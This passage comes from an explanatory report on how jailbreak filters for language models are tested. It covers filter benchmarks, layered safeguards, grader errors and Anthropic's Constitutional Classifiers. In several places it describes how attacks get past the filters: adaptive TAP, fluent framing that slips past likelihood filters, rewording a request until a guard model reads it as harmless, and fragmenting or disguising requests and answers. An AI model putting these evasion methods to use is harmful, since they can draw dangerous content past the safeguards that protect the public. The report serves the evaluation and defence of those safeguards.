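| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard's near-perfect detection of jailbreaks is therefore no evidence that it can distinguish them from harmless prompts. This undermines a claim in the paper's abstract, that at least one filter can detect nearly all the jailbreak techniques. PromptGuard alone would make that claim true of almost any set of prompts, including 417 harmless ones. PromptGuard also lowers the average pass rates in the paper's tables. CodeChameleon's average on Mistral is 31% across all six filters and 37% without PromptGuard.

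Without PromptGuard, the claim rests mainly on o3, whose pass rates never exceed 9%. But o3 flagged 14% of the harmless requests and cost about one US cent per sample. It also took about seven seconds per sample, compared with about 0.03 seconds for LlamaGuard. (The paper's text gives o3's time in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is far more plausible for a reasoning model.) At that speed and price, a company might use o3 for a small number of high-risk requests, but probably not for every message in a chat product.

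This result may come from how Xin and colleagues used PromptGuard's scores rather than from the filter itself. PromptGuard gives separate probabilities for jailbreaks and for injections, and they added the two together and flagged anything that scored above 0.99. Ordinary requests are also instructions, so they may all have received high injection scores. In *JailbreakRadar*, an earlier CISPA benchmark by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), the same PromptGuard model let through 90% of TAP's prompts. In the newer study it caught at least 94% of them on every target. The way the testers read the filter's scores probably explains more of this gap than the attack does.

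LlamaGuard's 6% is much better, although a chart of the same test shows it closer to 10%. Both figures probably overstate how often it would wrongly flag everyday traffic, since Xin and colleagues matched the harmless requests to the harmful ones by topic. Some of the "harmless" labels are also debatable, so flagging those requests isn't clearly a mistake. One asks for instructions for remotely accessing a cash machine, and another asks how the Columbine killers planned their attack.

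Even a small false positive rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones when most users are harmless. If 10 in every 1,000 requests were harmful and LlamaGuard performed as it did in this test, it would block about 10 harmful requests and 59 harmless ones.

The study also leaves a gap because it didn't disguise the harmless requests. InjecGuard flagged fewer than half of the plain harmful requests, yet it flagged every CodeChameleon prompt on six of the seven models. It was presumably reacting to the code around the request rather than the harm inside. If so, it might also block a programmer who asks for help with an ordinary decryption function, and the 6% in the table wouldn't show this. Putting the harmless requests through CodeChameleon as well would have shown whether the code alone triggers the filter.

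### An attack adapted to the filter

All the main results come from attacks that don't adapt to the filters, though several adapt to the model. The detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who copies a method from a paper and doesn't react to being blocked.

The final version of the paper adds what Xin and colleagues call a preliminary analysis of a better-informed attacker, again with Mistral-7B as the target. They changed only TAP's stopping rule. Normally TAP stops rewriting the prompt when the grader gives the target's answer a 10. In the adapted version, it continues if that answer fails OpenAI's moderation filter.

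| | No filter | Standard TAP, with filter | Adapted TAP, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.6% | 28.4% | 88.3% |
| Average rounds per goal | not given | 2.03 | 3.42 |

The filter reduced the standard attack's success rate by 69 percentage points and the adapted attack's by 9. The attacker needed about 1.4 extra rounds of rewriting per goal. Xin and colleagues read this as support for their main finding, since filters "meaningfully raise the cost of jailbreaking" even for attackers who try to evade them. That seems to overstate the filter's effect, because the attacking model was Vicuna-13B, which is small and free to download, and one more round with it takes very little compute. The result suggests instead that the detection rates in the rest of the paper could fall sharply once attackers try to evade the filters.

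The experiment covers only one attack, one filter and one small target model. OpenAI's filter was among the weaker ones against TAP, and LlamaGuard might have held up better. The description of the adapted attack mentions only the answer passing the filter, but the 28.4% for the standard attack matches the earlier result for checking both prompt and answer. If the adapted attack's 88.3% didn't include the prompt check, it overstates how well the adaptation worked.

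The test also had no account monitoring, which may be a hosted product's best chance of stopping a persistent attacker. TAP tries several drafts in each round, so the attacker would accumulate blocked requests along with each success. Those requests could get the account suspended, which would make extra rounds riskier than they are with the filter alone.

### Eight defences at once

In the earlier CISPA benchmark, Chu and colleagues ran 17 published attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, then applied eight defences, separately and all together. Most of the defences are filters, including three generations of LlamaGuard, but Self-Reminder only adds text that tells the model to respond responsibly.

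| Attack | ASR, no defences | ASR, all eight | Prompts that got past all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 16% | 19% |
| TAP | 65% | 19% | 23% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 36% | 55% |

LAA, which Xin and colleagues call Adaptive, was again the strongest attack on models without filters and useless against filters. Chu and colleagues attribute this to LAA's use of a known template, which makes its prompts resemble one another, so a classifier can learn the pattern. PAIR and TAP write new, natural-sounding prompts each time. DrAttack, which breaks the request into fragments that look harmless separately, kept more than half of its success rate against filters.

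The last column is close to a pass rate, and the third column is a joint success rate, so Chu and colleagues report a number that the newer study's main tables omit. For DrAttack, the two rates differ by 19 points.

TAP kept a 19% ASR against eight defences here, although LlamaGuard alone held it to 8% on Mistral in the newer study. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Chu and colleagues built theirs from five companies' usage policies, which forbid political campaigning and impersonation as well as violence. Models often answer such questions without any jailbreak, and the ASR with no attack was 42%. A safety classifier is also unlikely to flag a campaign leaflet. Some of the remaining 16% and 19% may therefore be material that few people would call dangerous, so the figures don't show that one in six requests for a weapon would get through.

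The two studies' results differ even more for OpenAI's moderation filter. It missed 99% of TAP's prompts in the earlier benchmark but caught about 70% of them on Mistral in the newer one. Xin and colleagues used the version that OpenAI labels "omni-moderation-latest", while Chu and colleagues describe a classifier with 11 categories, probably an older version. A test report that names only "OpenAI's moderation filter" could therefore refer to a version that catches most of an attack's prompts or one that catches almost none. A label ending in "latest" doesn't identify a specific version either.

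Neither study measured how long fixes took, but Chu and colleagues repeated some of their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024, without the eight defences. In mid-February OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 name to a newer version of the model, and every attack except PAIR became less effective. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and only two attacks became slightly less effective on it, although the methods were public the whole time.

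## The 2026 layered-safeguards study: what each filter stops and how graders miscount

Xin and colleagues adapted one attack to one filter. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, two researchers at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia adapted attacks to seven safeguards, first separately and then stacked. They found little support for the usual reason for stacking, which is that one safeguard will catch what another misses. One filter did nearly all the blocking, and a different kind of attack got past it far more often.

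### Seven safeguards and three kinds of attack

The targets, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B, are small models from 2023 that anyone can download. Vicuna complies easily, while Llama 2 refuses readily. The researchers assembled the safeguards themselves, so their results don't give rates for any company's product.

- The likelihood filter blocks a prompt if it contains a short stretch of text that the target model rates as very improbable.
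- The token-anomaly statistic looks for odd text without using a model.
- The guard model is a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. It checks both prompts and answers, so it is the closest of the seven to a vendor filter.
- Two probes are simple classifiers that read the target's internal activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer.
- The refusal-priming prompt adds an instruction that makes the model more inclined to refuse.
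- The perturbation aggregator makes four copies of the prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each and collects the model's answers. If most are refusals it returns a refusal, and otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

The priming prompt and the aggregator change how the model answers and never block anything, so they have no block rate.

The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, in three forms. Plain requests were unaltered. Suffix attacks added the same precomputed string of characters to every request. Fluent attacks surrounded the request with ordinary sentences, which a genetic search chose by trying new combinations over 30 generations. The search ran separately against each safeguard and favoured prompts that got past that safeguard, so the fluent attack was adaptive and the other two forms were static.

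| Share of prompts blocked (Vicuna) | Fluent | Suffix | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Probe, middle layer | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| Probe, early layer | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The likelihood filter blocked every suffix prompt and none of the 100 fluent ones because it measures how strange the text is, not how harmful. The suffixes come from a search that can use any characters, so they contain fragments that a language model would almost never predict. The fluent prompts contain only ordinary sentences, so no part of them stands out. The filter also let all the plain requests through, since a request for bomb-making instructions can be normal English. A tester who tried only one of the two attack types would therefore conclude that the filter stops either every attack or none.

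The guard model classifies the meaning of the text, and it blocked between 96% and 98% in all three classes on both targets.

A high block rate can also overstate a filter's effect, because some of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked about half of the fluent prompts. They came from the 48 requests for which the search had found no way past the probe, and the attack had succeeded on only 1 of those requests without the probe.

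### How often the attacks produced harmful answers

The researchers then had a language model grade the answers. They ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, so each ASR below is a share of 300 attempts on Vicuna. The last column comes from a second adaptive attack, in which another language model read the target's replies and reworded the request.

| Safeguard | Fluent | Suffix | Plain | Reworded by a model |
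|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 32% | 7% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 5% | 3% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 0% | 0% | 19% |

Only the guard model made a large difference against the fluent attack. Each search against a defended model started from the prompts found against the bare model and continued from there, so the priming prompt's 75% doesn't mean that the priming prompt helped the attacker.

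The aggregator's effect is small enough to need a statistical test. Each attempt without the aggregator was paired with one that used it, for the same request in the same run. In 43 pairs the attack succeeded only without the aggregator, and in 15 it succeeded only with it. The other 242 pairs had the same result both ways, so they don't show which arrangement is safer. If the aggregator did nothing, the 58 pairs that differed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 43 to 15 would occur about three times in 10,000.

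Pairing matters because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. The researchers estimate that the choice of request accounts for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds. Comparing the two totals leaves that variation in as noise, and the 95% confidence intervals around 74% and 65% overlap slightly. Comparing each request with itself removes most of that noise. The test probably still overstates the certainty a little, because the 300 pairs come from only 100 requests.

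Each pair shares a request but uses different prompts, because the search wrote new prompts for each safeguard. When the researchers sent identical prompts, written for the bare model, the aggregator cut the success rate from 76% to 54%. An attacker who adapts to the aggregator therefore seems to recover more than half of that 22-point loss.

On Llama 2, the ASR was 50% with the aggregator and 15% for the bare model, mostly because the search against the aggregator happened to find stronger prompts. Those prompts also worked on the bare model 42% of the time, so 15% was too low an estimate of what an attacker could get from the bare model.

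The rewording attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search, although it succeeded less often on the bare model. It also tried fewer prompts per request, with a median of 24 compared with 720. The genetic search leaves the harmful request intact among its framing sentences, and the guard model classifies the whole prompt as a jailbreak. The rewording attack changes the request itself until the guard model classifies it as harmless.

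The researchers point out that 81% of the rewording attempts still failed against the guard model. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model probably caused few of those failures. The priming prompt worked best against this attack, although it had no effect against the fluent one. A company that chose its safeguards from the fluent results would have kept the guard model and dropped the priming prompt.

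### Whether the safeguards fail together

Two safeguards are diverse, in the paper's sense, if they fail on different inputs. The researchers measure the opposite, correlated failure, with a coefficient written φ. It is 0 if one safeguard's failures tell you nothing about the other's and 1 if both fail on exactly the same inputs. If attacks get past the safeguards at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is:

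p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When φ is 0, the formula multiplies the rates at which attacks get past each layer, which assumes the layers fail independently. If 70% of attacks get past each of two safeguards, then 49% get past both when φ is 0, about 62% when φ is 0.6, and 70% when φ is 1.

Testers can measure φ by attacking each safeguard separately, listing the requests that succeeded, and correlating the lists, but any two lists will correlate if some requests are easy and others are hard. The researchers therefore ran the same attack three times on the model with no safeguards and correlated those lists, which gave an average φ of 0.62.

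Pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. The highest was 0.026 above the bare-model figure, but the three estimates behind that figure differed by up to 0.094. The researchers therefore couldn't show that any two safeguards shared a weakness that didn't come from the bare model. Most of the correlation (71% on one estimate) disappeared once they controlled for how easily the bare model answered each request.

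Pairs that included the guard model had values close to zero because it stopped nearly every fluent attack, leaving too few failures to correlate with anything. These low values are therefore not evidence of ideal diversity.

In a real product, every layer gets the same prompt, so the researchers also ran 800 of the attack prompts past every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1, but neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so the score doesn't show a shared blind spot. Two switched-off filters would score the same. Testing the bare model on the same prompts exposes the problem, and the researchers recommend always including that test.

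Different mechanisms can still complement each other, at least when nobody is adapting to them. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two language models checking the actions of AI agents missed many of the same cases, while a language model and a set of fixed rules missed mostly different ones.

The researchers then attacked the assembled stacks directly with the fluent attack.

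| Configuration (Vicuna) | ASR, fluent attack | Harmless prompts not answered |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model reduced successful attacks from nine to seven out of 300, a difference too small to be meaningful. It also raised the number of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 26 to 83 out of 100. With all seven safeguards, the system answered two of another 400 harmless prompts, which came from a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse wrongly.

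Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards together brought the attack success rate down to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. None of the four two-safeguard stacks tested did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

Separate tests of the six safeguards had suggested that the full stack would stop more attempts than it did. Only 47% of attempts succeeded against every safeguard when each was tested alone, ten percentage points below the success rate against the full stack. Multiplying the six success rates gives 14%, which is far too low, partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the product counts them six times.

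Testing each safeguard separately also underestimated how often harmless prompts would go unanswered. The full stack failed to answer 23 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had stopped. The priming prompt and the aggregator both change the model's behavior, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

### When the grader refuses to grade

The grader, which had its own safety training, refused to score 240 of the 8,003 answers. Those 240 answers weren't refusals, and they were about as long as the ones it scored.

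If the grader refuses to score an answer, a harness might record the attack as failed. That would have understated success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence except the guard model. The error is uneven because the grader refused most often where attacks had worked. Of the 240 refusals, 197 came from the fluent attack, and 152 of those answers turned out to be harmful. None of the refusals came from the guard model's runs, since it had blocked almost everything before it reached the grader. The mistake would have lowered the bare model's ASR from 74% to 66% and left the guard model's at 3%, making the filter look less useful than it was.

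Dropping the unscored answers would have given the bare model a result of about 73%. The error is small here only because the unscored answers were harmful about as often as the rest, which a tester can't know without grading them.

The researchers had a second grader, a reasoning model from another developer, score all 240 unscored answers, and it classified 167 as harmful. They also reported a range for each ASR, calculated by counting every unscored answer as harmless and then every one as harmful. For the bare model, the range was 66% to 75%. One researcher then read 197 of the unscored answers without knowing which safeguard had produced them, and agreed with the second grader on 151.

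The main grader also changed its verdict 4.7% of the time when it received the same answer twice, so the researchers graded each answer five times and took the majority verdict. In a sample of 618 answers weighted towards difficult cases, the human reader called 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the graders. Using the human labels where they existed raised the ASRs by up to six points. Errors of that size can't explain the gap between 74% and 3%, but they make the aggregator's nine-point improvement less certain.

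### Different graders, different winners

Graders that score every answer can disagree even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using no filters and 50 harmful requests per model. They scored the results with keyword matching, a trained classifier, and a larger language model following a written rubric.

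One attack translated each request into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back into English. Its attack success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, the highest of the eight attacks, but 2.7% under the model grader, the lowest.

Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and in this study one such answer out of four was enough. The researchers read the 50 answers selected from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but is no use to an attacker.

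The model grader wasn't always the strictest of the three. It gave DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, a 37.3% success rate, while the classifier gave it 0%, despite giving the translation attack 62.7%. The model grader may also have been biased, because the same model wrote the prompts for the attack it scored highest. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check its scores against independent human labels, so the 2.7% may not be the true rate either.

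In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models each sorted the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

On another 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance, while the reference grader labelled 128 that way. The two graders still agreed on 78% of the answers, because most were obvious refusals. Llama labelled most of the 128 as evasions, and it did especially badly on answers written as fiction or in the past tense. Agreement rates can therefore hide a grader that almost never reports a successful attack, but counting how often it used each label would reveal the problem. Bin Safi didn't test graders that choose only between "harmful" and "not harmful", which may not fail this way.

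### How the number of attempts changes the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many tries two of the attacks got on Vicuna. They kept the model and the grader the same.

| Attack | Original test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (one answer) | 66% (five answers) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches, up to 25 answers) | 16% (one search, up to five answers) |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the changed one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of answers, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points. But a paper could have reported either result as the ranking of the two attacks.

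Extra attempts also make it more likely that the grader will wrongly count a request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a grader mistakes 1% of harmless answers for successes, and its errors are independent, it will report a success for about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if every answer was harmless.

The researchers then sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, with no jailbreak, 100 times each. On a single try, all three graders had put the success rate at zero. After 100 tries, keyword matching put it at 100%, the classifier at 80% and the model grader at 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put it at about 42%. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text, but repetition alone seems to have produced harmful answers to a good share of the requests. An attack that gets 100 tries should therefore be compared with the plain request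 sent 100 times.

### What a harness should fix in advance

Most of these choices look like technical details, and a tester who makes them after seeing the results can move the ASR a long way without touching the model or the filter. A harness should fix at least the following before the first attack:

- **Success.** The plan should say what makes an answer harmful, and whether the ASR counts single answers or requests with at least one harmful answer.
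- **Attempts.** It should set the number of answers per request, how they divide into separate searches, and when a search stops. The plain requests should get the same number of tries.
- **The grader.** The exact version, the full instructions and the score threshold all matter. Testers should check the grader against human labels on the kinds of answer that the attacks produce, including translations and fiction.
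- **Missing scores.** A grader's refusal needs its own category in the log, and the plan should name a second grader to resolve it.
- **Repeats.** The whole experiment should run several times. In the layered-safeguards study, the first two runs put no pair of safeguards above the bare-model correlation, and the third put five above it.

A developer who retests a model after a repair has to use the same settings as in the first test. The rewriting attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 64% to 16% although nobody had changed the model. If a developer had installed a new filter between those two tests, they could have credited it with the entire 48-point drop.

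## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: one model tested with and without filters

Anthropic ran the same attacks on one of its models without and then with a set of filters that it calls Constitutional Classifiers. With the filters on, the attacks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. These figures are out of date because they describe a 2024 model and a filter design that Anthropic has since replaced. The comparison is still one of the cleanest published measurements of what a vendor filter adds.

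### How the filters are made

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the filter should block and allow. The version in the on/off test dealt only with chemical weapons. It prohibited topics such as acquiring and producing restricted chemicals, and allowed school chemistry and household products. It also allowed harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, which the filter left to the model's own refusals.

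A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals. Language models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data covers each subject in many forms. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors and fine-tunes language models on all of this data.

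The allowed list improves security as well as convenience. When Sharma and colleagues trained the filters without the examples generated from it, the filters caught far fewer attacks. A filter that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a lenient threshold to avoid blocking homework, which lets more attacks through.

The input classifier checks each prompt before it reaches the model. It blocks prompts about the forbidden subject and attempts to teach the model a secret code, whatever the message, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier. Someone playing a harmless cipher game could be blocked too.

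The output classifier gives a score after every token (a word or part of a word). The score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given the part written so far. If it passes a threshold, the answer stops. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually switch from using each score separately to using the highest score so far:

p(t) = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the score after token t. Using the maximum matches how a product behaves, since harmless text later in an answer can't undo a stop.

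In a test on 10,000 answers to attack prompts, the system blocked 96.7%, but it released harmful text before blocking 117 of those answers. A test harness that records every block as a failed attack would misclassify those 117.

### The same attacks with the filters off and on

The main test used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with filters built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues generated the attacks by applying combinations of known jailbreak methods to ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They counted an answer as harmful if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only answer, including at least two harmful ones.

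| | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| ASR (attack prompts) | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals and blocks, ordinary traffic | baseline | +0.38 percentage points |
| Computing cost | baseline | +23.7% |

The paper gives the filtered ASR only as "less than 5%". The exact figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Unlike in Fox's scans, the model, the attacks and the grading stayed the same, so the filters account for essentially all of the 82-point difference. The test also separates the filters' blocks from the model's own refusals. Claude's training stopped 14% of the attacks, and the filters stopped about 95% of the rest, a figure that a comparison of two finished products can't provide.

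The 86% success rate is high partly because Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on a helpful-only model, so it doesn't describe how often jailbreaks succeed in general. Some attacks used methods designed to get past classifiers, but none were adapted after these classifiers blocked them. Anthropic also built the model, the filters, the attacks and the grader, and used its jailbreak dataset to choose the filters' thresholds, which may have made the filters look slightly more effective than they are.

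The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic describes the rise as not statistically significant, but the filters may still block more conversations. Because a filter can only add refusals, the 19 extra blocks are real if both configurations ran on the same conversations. The only doubt then is how well the sample represents other traffic. A count of 19 in 5,000 is compatible with a true rise of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

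The filters affect chemistry questions more than ordinary traffic. In a sample of users' chemistry questions, Claude refused 3.6% on its own and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The 0.38-point figure applies only to the chemical-weapons filter. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with the broader constitution from their human red-teaming, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

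Anthropic also ran a second comparison with the filters on and off, using prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier prototype. An attack counted as successful if the response had at least half the detail of an answer from a helpful-only model.

| Configuration | ASR (sampled prompts) |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with its refusal training | about 14% |
| Same model with the input filter | 2% |
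| Same model with both filters | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers had changed their questions to get past the filters, which apparently left many of the questions with little value to an attacker. A filter can therefore reduce harm even when a prompt gets through, and an ASR that counts only blocks would not reflect this.

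Refusal training removed about two points, and the input filter removed another 12. The output filter removed 1.5, partly because it was added after the input filter. If Sharma and colleagues had added it first, it might have caught many of the prompts that the input filter blocked.

### A private bounty and a public challenge

Before the paper came out, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack that prototype in a two-month bug bounty run through HackerOne, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise each report once after learning which answers had passed.

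The prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. A filter that blocks that much should be hard to jailbreak, so the bounty is much weaker evidence about a usable filter than one might expect from the number of hours spent.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels.

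| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one level |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The hour totals are approximate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the bounty's total from usage logs and participants' reports, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic's figures for the challenge exclude people who never passed a level. Including them gives 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours.

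None of the 113 reports in the bounty showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model. One seemed to, but Anthropic found that a bug had released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifier. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier alone, but in a test of the complete product it would be a successful attack, since the attacker gets the answers whichever part fails.

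In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grader instead of the filters. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. Others asked for very long answers, which scored points because of their length.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days of the public challenge. Four entrants did so in the last two days, after Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the borderline one had to be given parts of the answer and changed for some questions.

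The automatic grader refused to score about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. The layered-safeguards study had the same problem, but in this test participants could run the grader again. Anthropic estimates that only 0.26% of results would have changed.

Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week and told participants immediately whether an answer had passed. A real attacker would have to judge the answers without that feedback, and might lose their account after setting off the filters repeatedly. The five days are therefore a poor estimate of how long the filters would last in a product.

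### What "universal" leaves out

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap.

In the bounty, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question with at least half the detail the helpful-only model gave. Four reports did so for the hardest question, and nine did so for more than six of the ten questions. The filters didn't fail under Anthropic's rule, but they would have failed dozens of times under a rule that counted single harmful answers. The results also depend on how much detail is required. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions.

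Their reason for the stricter rule is the attacker they have in mind, a person without expertise who needs reliable help with many steps and can't check the answers. They illustrate this with a simple model. A helpful-only assistant gives the attacker a 95% chance of completing each step. With the filters, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting equally good help and a 40% chance of getting half the detail, which leaves only a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then:

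0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without filters and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with them. This is a reduction of about 36,000 times. (Sharma and colleagues report a median of about 100,000 from simulations of the same model.)

Over five steps, the filters reduce the chance by a factor of only about three. If one answer is enough to do harm, the argument for counting only universal jailbreaks mostly no longer applies. In the model, each step is also a single, independent attempt, although a real attacker could retry a failed step or combine several partial jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues checked for combinations by pooling each participant's reports, and the best participant got full detail on six of the ten questions. They based the 60% figure on that result.

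A universal jailbreak completely violates the model's assumption of independence, because an attacker who has one gets good help at every step. But a test that looks only for universal jailbreaks can find none while particular dangerous answers remain available. People still disagree about which jailbreaks count as universal. Willison (2026) noted that in June 2026 Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its model Claude Mythos. Anthropic classed the jailbreak that had led to a response from the US government as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

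### The successor and the attacks on it

Further testing showed that the original design had a structural weakness, because the input filter checked only the prompt and the output filter checked only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that exploited this. One scatters a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble it. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only when read with the prompt.

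These attacks also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA's hardest questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the gap between those two results because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic's first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters. To save money, Anthropic then put a cheaper classifier in front, which sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a block.

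In the final version, the cheap first stage is a probe on the model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's caught more attacks than using either alone. These tests used stored prompts, so the benefit of combining them could be smaller against an adaptive attacker.

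Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer at least six of eight CBRN questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair, rebuilt | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
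| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of the classifiers adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the original.

The security gain is less certain. The final version had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as weak as the old pair, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The guarded model, the rewards and half of the questions also changed between versions. Cunningham and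 colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifier provides most of the protection. They may be right, but this comparison is less controlled than the 2025 on/off test.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals measured for the chemical-weapons filter in 2025. The rebuilt version of the old pair of filters blocked 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about 32%. The two middle versions blocked less than the final one. The 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, includes any harmful requests that the filter correctly blocked.

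No participant in the final campaign, which took about 1,700 hours, found a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty on the two-classifier version hadn't found one either, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. When a bounty turns up no universal jailbreak, it therefore shows only that those participants didn't find one in the time they had, and better-equipped attackers may find one.

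Better-equipped attackers soon got past the classifiers. In February 2026 UK AISI announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. By May, tests in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) showed that the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier on three Claude models, while reducing the models' capability by less than 5%. The sample is small, and because the tests scored only the classifier, account monitoring might have stopped such an attacker earlier. But these results supersede the January finding of no universal jailbreak, and they weaken the hope that attackers can get past the filter only by giving up much of the model's capability.

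### Repairing a filter by retraining it

Xander Davies said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team of government testers had found attacks on these classifiers, reported them to Anthropic and helped to fix the weaknesses. The usual fix is to retrain the filter on the new attack.

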